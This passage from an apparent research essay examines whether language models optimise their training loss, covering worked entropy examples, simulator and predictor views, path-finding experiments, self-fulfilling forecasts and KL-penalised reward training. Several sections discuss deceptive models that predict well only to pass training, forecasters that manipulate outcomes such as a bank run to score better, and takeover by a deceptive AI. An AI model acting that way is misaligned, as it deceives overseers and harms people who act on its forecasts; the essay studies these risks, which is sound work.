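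The paper's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always describe the goal in more detail. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where an agent that heads for the nearest of four goal squares looks as though it wants only that one. The observer could remove the nearest square and see whether the agent goes to the next, but each experiment settles only one distinction.

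The paper also considers two mice that watch each other while searching for the same cheese. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. MEG leaves out this mutual adjustment because it treats everything apart from the decisions it scores as a fixed environment. Methods from game theory can include this adjustment, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper instead recommends watching AI agents interact in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them. It acknowledges that these simulations would have to anticipate how people will use such agents.

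## A pretrained language model: what its loss function defines

An observer had to guess the utility functions of the mouse and the agents on a grid, but a base model's developers have already written down a candidate, the cross-entropy loss, which anyone can measure on a sample of text. The claim that the model minimises its loss therefore looks testable. However, it is hard to decide which of the model's outputs the claim covers, and on which texts.

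### Entropy and error

Suppose that in a model's training text, "tomorrow will be" comes before "wet" 70 per cent of the time and before "dry" 30 per cent of the time, and nothing earlier in the text gives any further clue. The model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

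The term −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a predictor with the true probabilities would have. The term Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss due to errors in the model's probabilities. It is 0 if those probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

The expected loss here is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.765 nats. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats, so the divergence is 0.154 nats. Further training can reduce the expected loss by at most this 0.154, which requires moving the model's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3.

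So the description does exclude some models, such as one that keeps giving "wet" 0.9, which isn't minimising its expected loss. But the true probabilities of real text are unknown, so nobody can split a measured loss into the text's entropy and the excess due to the model. Researchers can still compare two models on the same text, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels out. However, two models with the same loss can make different predictions. A model that gave "wet" 0.425 and "dry" 0.575 would also have an expected loss of 0.765 nats, although it wrongly ranks "dry" as more likely.

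### What counts as the action

To treat the loss as a utility function, an observer has to decide what the model's action is. Suppose the action is to report probabilities, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. Reporting q for "wet" then has an expected utility of 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7, so a maximiser reports the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

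Now suppose the action is to name one token, with a utility of 1 if the token is right and 0 if it is wrong. Always naming "wet" is right 70 per cent of the time. Randomly naming "wet" 70 per cent of the time and "dry" 30 per cent of the time is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A maximiser would therefore always name "wet", and its text would never mention a dry day.

The action could also be a whole passage. Suppose a two-word passage starts with "rain" with probability 0.6 and "sun" with probability 0.4. Four equally likely words can follow "rain", but only one can follow "sun". Each of the four passages that start with "rain" then has probability 0.15, while the one that starts with "sun" has probability 0.4. A maximiser scored on guessing the whole passage therefore starts with "sun", even though "rain" is the best guess for the first word alone.

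Pretraining scores the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. A program that samples from an accurate model will sometimes print a less likely word, so the sampled text doesn't maximise the number of correct words. The term "maximiser of predictive accuracy" can therefore describe the model's probabilities, but not the text that users read.

### Prompts outside the training data

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In 2021, a contributor to an online forum asked what exactly its "base objective" was, using Hubinger and colleagues' term for the training objective. The contributor wanted to know what it would look like if GPT-3 had learned some other goal. If it had, it should do much worse on its training objective in use than in training. Checking this requires defining the objective for text that GPT-3 never trained on.

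The contributor listed four candidates. They differ on a prompt such as the opening of a news report dated 2040:

| Candidate objective | What it implies for the 2040 report |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Whatever word somebody actually writes next is correct |
| Predict the next word as if the text were typical internet text from 2019 | The best prediction continues the report as a 2019 writer would, probably as fiction |
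| Predict the next word as if the text were a weighted random sample from the training dataset | Undefined, if the opening isn't in the dataset |
| The same, but leaving out any text in the dataset that GPT-3 happened not to see | Undefined, and also undefined for the text left out |

The dataset versions are undefined here because they depend on the share of passages with this opening that continue with each word. If no passage has this opening, that share is zero divided by zero. The contributor thought these versions fitted OpenAI's procedure best, but worried that they made it impossible by definition for GPT-3 to do badly on new text.

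One reply accepted the dataset version and its gap. There is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on a text it never trained on. People can ask what signal it would have received if OpenAI had included the text, but OpenAI didn't include it.

Evan Hubinger thought this was the wrong question and suggested asking for GPT-3's training story, an account of what kind of model its developers wanted and why training would produce it. People could then discuss whether those reasons justify expecting the desired model rather than, for example, a deceptive one, without settling what technically counts as the base objective.

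The dataset version is the most accurate record of what OpenAI did, but it has the same weakness as the cleaning robot's table of rewards, which needed a new entry for every room. Most long prompts are new, and the dataset version makes no predictions about them. The 2019 version does, but many other collections of text could contain the same training passages, and the training procedure doesn't determine which collection to use. Anyone who uses the 2019 version is assuming something about how the model generalises, and needs the kind of reasons Hubinger wanted people to discuss.

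### Simulators and predictors

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous author janus, compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine what happens next from any starting point, whether it contains an animal with goals or only rocks. Similarly, the model continues any prompt, and the characters in the text can have goals that the model doesn't share. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things in its text simulacra.

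janus accepts that some utility function trivially fits any system, but argues that it would be a poor summary of what these models learn. The people who wrote the training text had incompatible goals and rarely chose the best way to achieve them. Many tokens, such as the year in a date, report facts and aren't attempts to achieve anything. Also, when the next token is uncertain, the loss favours spreading probability over several tokens, while a maximiser isn't supposed to become more random when it is uncertain. This last argument holds only if the action is the sampled token. If the action is the reported probabilities, spreading them out is exactly what a maximiser would do.

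If the prompt is the record so far of a game by the club player who misses knight forks, an accurate simulator should blunder about as often as she does, but if the prompt is a grandmaster's game, it should avoid her blunders. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from a blunder after one prompt that the model can't play well. janus compares this mistake to blaming the laws of physics when a student fails an exam. If a model played equally strong chess after both prompts, the simulator description would be wrong about chess.

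The essay also acknowledges that many different rules could predict the training text equally well and still disagree about new prompts. It leaves open which of them a model would learn. (janus doubts that such a model would try to make its own predictions come true, because its outputs have no effect on the text in pretraining.)

A commenter on the essay doubted that having a "prediction objective" explains these models' behaviour. A model trained to work out a whole page internally before being scored would also have a prediction objective, but the commenter would expect that training to produce general problem-solving and much more instrumental reasoning than GPT models show. The commenter thought that scoring one token at a time explains much more of the models' behaviour. The commenter also thought that GPT models solve many problems that nobody could solve by simulating, step by step,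 the process that produced the text.

Somebody replied that pretraining isn't so narrowly focused on the next token. When a transformer predicts a late token, it uses calculations it made at earlier ones, so training on an error at the fiftieth token changes how the model processes the third. The commenter partly conceded this. The two views are compatible if we separate the model's calculations from its choice of words. Training adjusts the calculations at the third token so that they help predict the fiftieth, but it doesn't teach the model to favour a third token that would make the fiftieth easier to predict, because the training text fixes both tokens.

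In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that GPT models are predictors, and that calling them imitators or simulators is misleading, because predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing something similar. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors in ascending order, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it. Since 8633 determines the factors, they add nothing to the entropy, and any loss on them is divergence. If the primes had hundreds of digits, the list would still be easy to write, but no known method would let an ordinary computer predict the factors in a reasonable time.

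Yudkowsky made a similar argument about mistakes. A club chess player loses her queen because she doesn't see a fork, but someone predicting the blunder has to know both that the fork is there and that she will miss it. He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models that learned it thought like humans.

A critic replied that the easiest way to predict a player's systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it, which would give the predictor the same blind spot. The critic also objected that Yudkowsky was describing a predictor without practical limits, and that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of what a real system learns from it. Another reply gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would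 require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games is no closer to breaking it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that these models are best thought of as predictors, but said that the loss function alone leaves open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or does it through those predictions. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might work out 408 internally and then print it, or it might reach 408 by printing the steps a person would write: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408.

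Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story turns out with the prediction it reaches by imitating a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the step-by-step prediction is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each method was better in some ways, because models have learned a lot about news stories that people don't know. An extremely good predictor would barely need the human steps. But Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models got that good, so he considered the question empirical.

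Participants in the same discussion considered whether a model trained only on human chess games could play better than humans. One thought it would learn how humans play and lose badly to a chess engine. Another pointed out that a text can give the result before the moves, so a user could start the prompt with "White wins" and might get superhuman play. The answer may lie between these views. Suppose that in some position people choose a knight move and a bishop move equally often, and White wins 60 per cent of the games with the knight move and 40 per cent of those with the bishop move. Then 60 per cent of the games White won contain the knight move, so after a prompt that starts with "White wins", an accurate predictor gives that move a probability of 0.6. This is better than the human rate of 0.5, but a system that maximised its chance of winning would play the knight move every time.

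### When training misses the best predictor

These descriptions all assume that training produces a reasonably accurate predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simple task where training fails to do this, even though the test problems were exactly the same kind as the training problems.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from the common criticism that small errors add up as a model generates text. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing an error. That criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, whereas they were concerned with teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training.

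In their task, several separate paths lead out from the centre of a network of numbered points. The prompt lists all the links in random order, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The answer is the list of points from the centre to the goal. Suppose the paths are 12–5–31–8 and 12–40–7–22, and the goal is 8. The answer is 12, 5, 31, 8, which is easiest to find by following the links backwards from 8 to 31, then 5, then 12.

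During training, the model is given 12 and 5 when it predicts 31. It can find 31 by following the link outwards from 5, without using the goal, and it can find 8 the same way. Only the first step, from 12 to either 5 or 40, requires tracing the path back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut of following links outwards the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

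They trained each model on 200,000 problems and tested it on new networks of the same shape. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, the largest model they used, on paths of five points:

| Number of paths | Guessing a path | Standard training | Answer written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
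| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

After standard training, the model did no better than guessing. To check that it was using the shortcut, the researchers gave it a random first step. On networks with up to ten paths, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

The model solved almost every problem when it was trained to write the answer from the goal back to the centre, so it was capable of the task. Hiding the earlier answer tokens in training, which forced the model to predict the whole path from the prompt, also worked except on the hardest networks, but mostly failed with smaller models. In the last column, the researchers trained the model on the first step alone, and it still guessed. They concluded that the first step is very hard to learn by itself. Training on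 the later steps could have helped the model learn to trace the path back one link at a time, but the shortcut lets it predict those steps without learning to do this.

The models with standard training usually got every training problem right because they had memorised the first steps. A model that traced paths back from the goal would have done equally well on those problems, so training performance can't distinguish the two. On new problems, the trained models guess the first step, while a model that traces paths back would achieve the lowest possible loss. With five paths, a model that gives each first step an equal chance has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on that step. All of this loss is divergence, because each problem has only one correct answer and the entropy is therefore 0.

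Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their explanation isn't a formal proof, that they didn't test very large models, and that the failure may not affect ordinary text. They suspect it affects stories, because an author has to decide on a twist before writing the events that lead up to it.

Later work suggests that the failure depends heavily on details of the task. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure in all 11 runs at each size tested. But every run succeeded when the prompt kept each path's links together in order and gave the question before the network. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later pointed out that the first step is then always a fixed number of places before the goal. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems.

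The 2025 experiments kept the links shuffled and instead randomly hid or replaced some of the correct earlier points during training, a common way of adding noise. Models could then learn the task, though less reliably as the networks grew. Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim against next-token prediction is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) still attributes the shortcut to standard training. It studies how training a model to predict several future tokens at once helps it plan.

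### Two ways to fit the same text

Nagarajan also helped to show that standard training can succeed on the same kind of network. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise the links of one very large network during training, so the prompt only had to contain the goal. They trained the model on the paths to some goals and tested it on the others. On networks of up to 50,000 points, the model predicted the first step with up to 100 per cent accuracy, even when they trained it on only the first step of each path.

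A model could memorise the links in two ways that fit the training data equally well. It could store a table of which points are neighbours, but finding the first step of a ten-link path would then take ten lookups in a row, which is very hard to learn without help on the steps in between. It could also store a kind of map, with points on the same path close together, so that finding the first step takes a single comparison.

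The trained models had formed maps. This is surprising because, in tests on tiny networks, a table took only 2 steps of training to form and a map took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including that the models were too small to store a table. In a much simpler type of network, they traced the map to how training lowers the cross-entropy loss, but they did not settle why deep networks form maps. A low loss on the links doesn't show whether a model contains a table or a map.

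In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues more generally that next-token prediction shaped the model, but the model's internal steps don't have to be about tokens. He is answering people who dismiss AI systems as "just" next-token predictors. He compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though someone doing a maths problem is thinking about maths, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. He thinks predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting what its senses will detect next, is a closer comparison, though not an exact one.

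One of his examples is research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is good evidence against the idea that a language model only looks up how often one token follows another. But the calculation helps Claude predict whether a line break comes next, so it is compatible with the view that Claude's internal steps serve prediction. The comparison with evolution shows that a system doesn't have to represent the criterion that shaped it, but we would have to examine a particular model to find out whether it does.

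## A forecast that can make itself true

If a model had accurate prediction as a learned goal, its behaviour on fixed text wouldn't reveal it, because the best way to pursue that goal there is to predict well. The goal could show only where the model's output affects what happens next. There, a model with this goal would choose outputs that make the later text, or the world, easier to predict, while a model that only predicts would have no such preference.

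### Two accurate forecasts

Suppose a language model publishes the probability that a town's outdoor market will open tomorrow, and the stallholders read it. If the model publishes 0.5, many of them stay at home and the market opens on half of such days. If it publishes 0.95, nearly all of them turn up and the market opens on 95 per cent of such days. Either forecast is correct once published. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

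The expected log loss is 0.693 nats for the first forecast and 0.199 for the second, because an event that nearly always happens is easier to predict than a coin toss. A model that chose its forecast to minimize expected loss would therefore announce 0.95. If a forecast of 0.05 also came true when announced, it would have the same expected loss, so the model's choice does not depend on whether the market ought to open.

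Training on fixed text does not reward this preference. Suppose the training text records 100 similar past days, and the market opened on 50 of them. A model that gives "open" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 1.52 rather than 0.199. The model's outputs cannot change the records, so training moves it towards 0.5.

Now suppose the developers publish the model's forecasts, wait to see whether the market opens, and use reinforcement learning to reward a low loss. On some days the forecast is near 0.5 and on others it is near 0.95. The higher forecasts receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common, even if nobody intended the model to influence the market.

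Between these cases, developers might publish the forecasts, record what happened, and train the model on the records as ordinary text. Let f(p) be the chance that the market opens after the model announces p. The expected loss then changes with p at this rate:

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true chance and is 0 at every fixed point. The second term is the gain from changing the event. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes follows only the first term, because it treats each outcome as given. If the forecast settles, it settles at a fixed point, but which one depends on where the model started, not on which is easier to predict.

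### Scoring a forecaster who has influence

A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, rewards honest forecasts, but most research on these rules assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0.

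The formula above shows why. Suppose the market's chance of opening is 0.35 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.611. If the forecast is 0.9 instead, the chance rises to 0.8 and the expected loss falls to 0.545. The exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the error of 0.1 raises it.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The three honest forecasts in their example are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table adds two dishonest forecasts, and its losses are calculated from their formula for how readers react.

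| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.302 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.252 |

A system that minimised its expected loss would announce about 0.97 and probably bring down the bank. Announcing 0.1 would be honest and leave the bank fairly safe, but the expected loss would be higher.

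A different scoring rule can fix part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But the rule has to make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. If several forecasts are honest, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

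With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones. In simulations with five outcomes and a common scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives about this distance. A language model chooses between many thousands of tokens, so the result for two outcomes would rarely help.

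In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the yes-or-no event it predicts. Chan's model also lets the user audit the forecaster, and he proposed a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

All these results concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it maximises its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a system that matches its forecast to its model of the world without considering the forecast's effects. They think training purely on historical data could produce such a system. If its model of the world then adjusts to each forecast it considers, it can settle only on an honest forecast, but it doesn't deliberately choose the most predictable one. The theorems therefore establish what a base model would do if its objective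 were to maximise its score, but not whether it has that objective.

### Scored at every token

In two posts from 2023, a writer using the name porby argued that prediction training is unlikely to give a model goals of this kind. He accepted that a utility function could describe a base model but thought the description misleading, because people associate utility functions with agents that take many steps towards a distant result.

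porby used "instrumentality" for the degree to which a model takes instrumental actions. If an agent gets a reward only after thousands of moves in a game, nearly everything it learns to do is instrumental. A predictor gets its score as soon as it outputs its probabilities, so it has no preparatory actions for training to reinforce. He noted that existing models trained purely on prediction didn't visibly act to make their predictions come true.

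According to the second post, such a model's utility function would be broad, because it covers every context in the training data, and dense, because it scores every output. It would also be shallow, because the model satisfies it completely by giving the right output in each context. A model with these values would have no use for money or a faster computer, since neither would make its current output more correct.

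Some ways of training a predictor don't have this effect. porby imagined developers who score a long passage with a separate critic and let that score affect how the model chooses its first words. The model would then choose those words partly as a means to a better score. He also imagined a model that has to explore a building, collect clues and trick gatekeepers before it may predict a single token. Its final task would be the same as a base model's, but he thought it would be far more likely than a base model to value correct predictions, possibly even outside training.

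One commenter objected to the words "utility" and "reward", arguing that in decision theory and reinforcement learning they apply to outcomes or states of the world, whereas the loss applies to the output itself. porby replied that an agent is part of the world, so its own behaviour can be part of an outcome it values. He added that developers already combine rewards for outcomes with rewards for behaviour. A robot rewarded only for reaching the 100-metre mark may never learn to walk, so they also reward it for moving forwards. If they added rewards until every movement had its own score, the result would resemble a predictive loss.

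porby's reply is correct, but it makes the description hard to test. A utility function over outputs in each context is the kind that Shah used for the twitching robot, and some function of that kind fits every policy. The description of a predictor avoids being vacuous only because existing text fixes the scores before anyone looks at the model. On a prompt with no recorded continuation, nothing fixes them.

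porby acknowledged much the same gap. The dense loss constrains a model far less outside the training distribution, so a model could in principle predict the training text extremely well while having some other aim that affects its behaviour elsewhere. He doubted that training would produce one. It would have to outperform simpler models that just predict, and it would have to acquire its aim early while already knowing enough to hide it. He gave these as expectations and asked for experiments.

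He also agreed with a commenter that a pure predictor could be dangerous even without any aim of its own. Somebody could have it predict a conversation among ten skilled planners and connect its output to the internet. The planning would come from the simulated characters, as in the simulator picture, but it would affect the real world.

### The Predict-O-Matic

A short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes the opposite worry. Its forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, is only supposed to make accurate predictions, but it ends up interfering with the world. For example, if it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and the price goes up.

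Readers of the story disagreed about whether such a machine would look for predictions that come true because it makes them. One argued that it wouldn't by default, because it might know that a certain machine makes influential forecasts without recognising that machine as itself, just as people can have brains without knowing neuroscience. Another replied that training favours simple models, and that a model that has to represent its own forecasts would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make and represent them. A third thought the training setup mattered most. If the machine's predictions affect the data it trains on, training should eventually find a model that exploits this. If developers train it on data it can't affect and then freeze it, training probably won't produce such a model.

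A forecast can also make itself true without the forecaster aiming for this. Suppose someone often asks the machine what she will do next and tends to follow the answer. Her behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers fit her even better. Similarly, a shop that forecasts sales of 50 loaves, orders 50 and sells out has a perfect record, even if 100 people wanted a loaf. So if the world becomes more predictable around a forecaster, that doesn't show that the forecaster was aiming for this.

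*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this worry to language models. It mostly assumes that a predictive model picks each output as the best prediction available, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict, but it acknowledges that this assumption could fail. When a model is trained on historical text, its predictions don't influence that text, so training gives it no incentive either to account for such influence or to ignore it. What the model does when people start acting on its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

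They compare several things a capable language model could be internally. One is a predictive model, which outputs whatever its sources, such as a set of websites between 2015 and 2022, would most probably show next. Another is an agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss, and so outputs whatever it estimates would score best if the current prompt were part of training. On ordinary text the two would give the same probabilities. An agent that maximises long-run accuracy could give different ones even on ordinary text, because it might score badly on some tokens in order to make later ones easier to predict.

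Their main reason for optimism is that prediction is a simple goal. Predicting text already requires a detailed understanding of the world, and once a model has that, the goal "predict the next token" takes little more to describe. A model that aims at prediction therefore needn't be much more complicated than a deceptive one, which pursues some other goal and predicts well only to get through training. This is a reason to expect a predictive model rather than a deceptive one. It is a much weaker reason to expect a model that simply predicts over one whose goal is for its predictions to turn out accurate, since both goals are short to describe.

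Even a model whose only objective is the accuracy of its current prediction could do harm if it accounts for the effects of announcing that prediction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the most predictable worlds aren't generally good ones, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They suggest asking the model about a world in which nobody reads its forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model may infer that something strange has happened in that world, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI system. If users ask only about the past, the model's information still includes its own existence, so its account of the past may lead up to its own creation. The researchers conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

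### Preparing for later tokens

Language models compute some of what they need for later tokens in advance, which might look like evidence of steering. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what it needs for the current prediction, and that information also helps later.

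"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether transformers prepare for later tokens or only leave "breadcrumbs", which are information computed for the current prediction that also helps with later ones. Some of the transformers were trained "myopically", meaning that an error at a late token didn't adjust the calculations at earlier ones. A model trained this way never learns to make its current prediction worse in order to prepare for later ones. If it still does as well as a normal model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance.

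The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step the model receives a random number. Usually it just has to repeat the number, but with some probability it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sines and add them up. It is hard for a small network to calculate ten sines at once, but easy to calculate one at each step and store it. When sums came up on 10 per cent of steps, the normally trained model had an error of 0.016 and the myopic one 0.97, on a scale where always answering 0 gives 1.26. The normally trained model still stored the sines when sums came up on only 1 per cent of steps, although about 90 per cent of the stored values were never used.

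The results for ordinary text were less clear. Myopic training made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in one with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the internal state of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The features that looked most like products of pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than the features the model uses for its immediate prediction. This again favours breadcrumbs, at least for information that a linear map can read. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on artificial grammars a model's internal state mostly held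 information about the next few tokens, while on path-finding problems it held a good deal about much later ones.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it starts a line, then writes the line to lead up to that word. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's internal state already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the end of the next line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

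None of this is steering text to be predictable. A poet also picks the rhyme first, so a model has to do something similar to predict a poem well. To count as steering, the model would have to prefer "rabbit" because it makes the rest of the poem easier to predict, and choose it more often than poets would in the same place. (Claude 3.5 Haiku has also had post-training, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about base models.)

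Training rewards preparation but not steering, because the training text is fixed. In the two-word passages from the previous section, the first word is "rain" with probability 0.6 and "sun" with probability 0.4. Four equally likely words can follow "rain", but only one can follow "sun". If the model raises its probability for "sun" from 0.4 to 0.9, its expected loss on the first word rises by 0.75 nats and its loss on the second doesn't change.

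But when the model generates its own text, starting with "sun" 90 per cent of the time would cut the average uncertainty about the second word from 0.83 nats to 0.14. A model with the long-run goal could exploit this.

### Looking for steering directly

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test directly whether a base model chooses words to make its later text easier to predict. An earlier project by Murphy and a collaborator looked for steering as a sign that language models aren't myopic. A reader discussing the project raised the case of a prompt that describes an AI assistant that never says anything offensive. A model given this prompt might avoid a word because it would lead to an offensive dialogue, but a myopic model would also avoid it, because the description makes the word unlikely. Apparent steering is therefore evidence against myopia only if the prompt doesn't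 explain it.

Another researcher suggested adapting a test designed for learning algorithms. A system repeatedly plays a game against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises its reward at the next step, so a system that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate. But some systems trained only on immediate reward, with a particular form of Q-learning (a method that estimates how much reward each action brings), learned to cooperate. This can happen if the system tends to repeat its actions. It then usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when the reward is higher, and the learning method wrongly attributes the higher reward to the current action. So a system trained only on immediate reward may still give up reward now for reward later.

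The test is hard to apply to a language model because its training text describes people who cooperate, and the model may be imitating them. The researcher proposed training the model on the game with immediate rewards, and others suggested using situations so unfamiliar that imitation couldn't explain the result.

Another experiment could adapt the causal test that Kenton and colleagues used for the mouse. An experimenter could build prompts in which one of two equally natural words leads to more predictable text, check which word the model chooses more often, then swap the continuations and train the model on the new pattern. A model that steers towards predictable text should switch words, while one that only predicts should keep choosing each word as often as it appears in the text. The swap is needed because predictable output alone isn't evidence of steering. Base models sometimes get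 stuck repeating a phrase, which makes their text very easy to predict, but this has a simpler explanation. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, another repeat is often the best prediction, and pretraining never penalises the model for the loops that its own samples start.

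## A chat assistant after further training

After developers train a base model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers or on whether it completes tasks, next-token prediction is at best part of the resulting assistant's training objective. Prediction could still describe the assistant's behaviour, if the assistant answers as an accurate predictor of some kind of text would. It could also be a goal the assistant has learned, if the base model had that goal and the later training didn't remove it.

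### Reward with a penalty for change

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of training on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the model they started with. They maximise this quantity:

expected reward − β × (divergence of the new model from the starting model)

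The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the number β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given change. The starting model has usually had some instruction tuning, but the examples treat it as a base model for simplicity.

Suppose a user sends an angry message. The base model gives a sharp reply with probability 0.7 and a polite one with probability 0.3, and the reward is 0 for the sharp reply and 1 for the polite one. The model with the highest penalised reward follows this rule:

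new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, the sharp reply gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 and the polite one gets 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 before the division. Z is their sum, 1.52, so the polite reply has a probability of 0.82 / 1.52 = 0.54. If β is 0.25, exp(1/β) is 54.6 and the probability of the polite reply rises to 0.96.

The table compares three models when β is 1:

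| Model | Chance of a polite reply | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model that follows the rule | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Always polite | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

A few lines of algebra show that, for any new model, the penalised reward equals β ln Z minus β times that model's divergence from the model the rule gives. The first term is the same for every new model, so the penalised reward is highest when the divergence is 0, which happens only if the new model follows the rule exactly.

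Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the text with the highest reward, even if other texts scored almost as high. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They note that researchers have seen less fluent and more repetitive text after reward training in translation, summarisation and several other tasks. A better reward model wouldn't prevent the collapse. Even if one reply really were the best, people wouldn't want the model to produce only that reply.

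### Reading the result as a prediction

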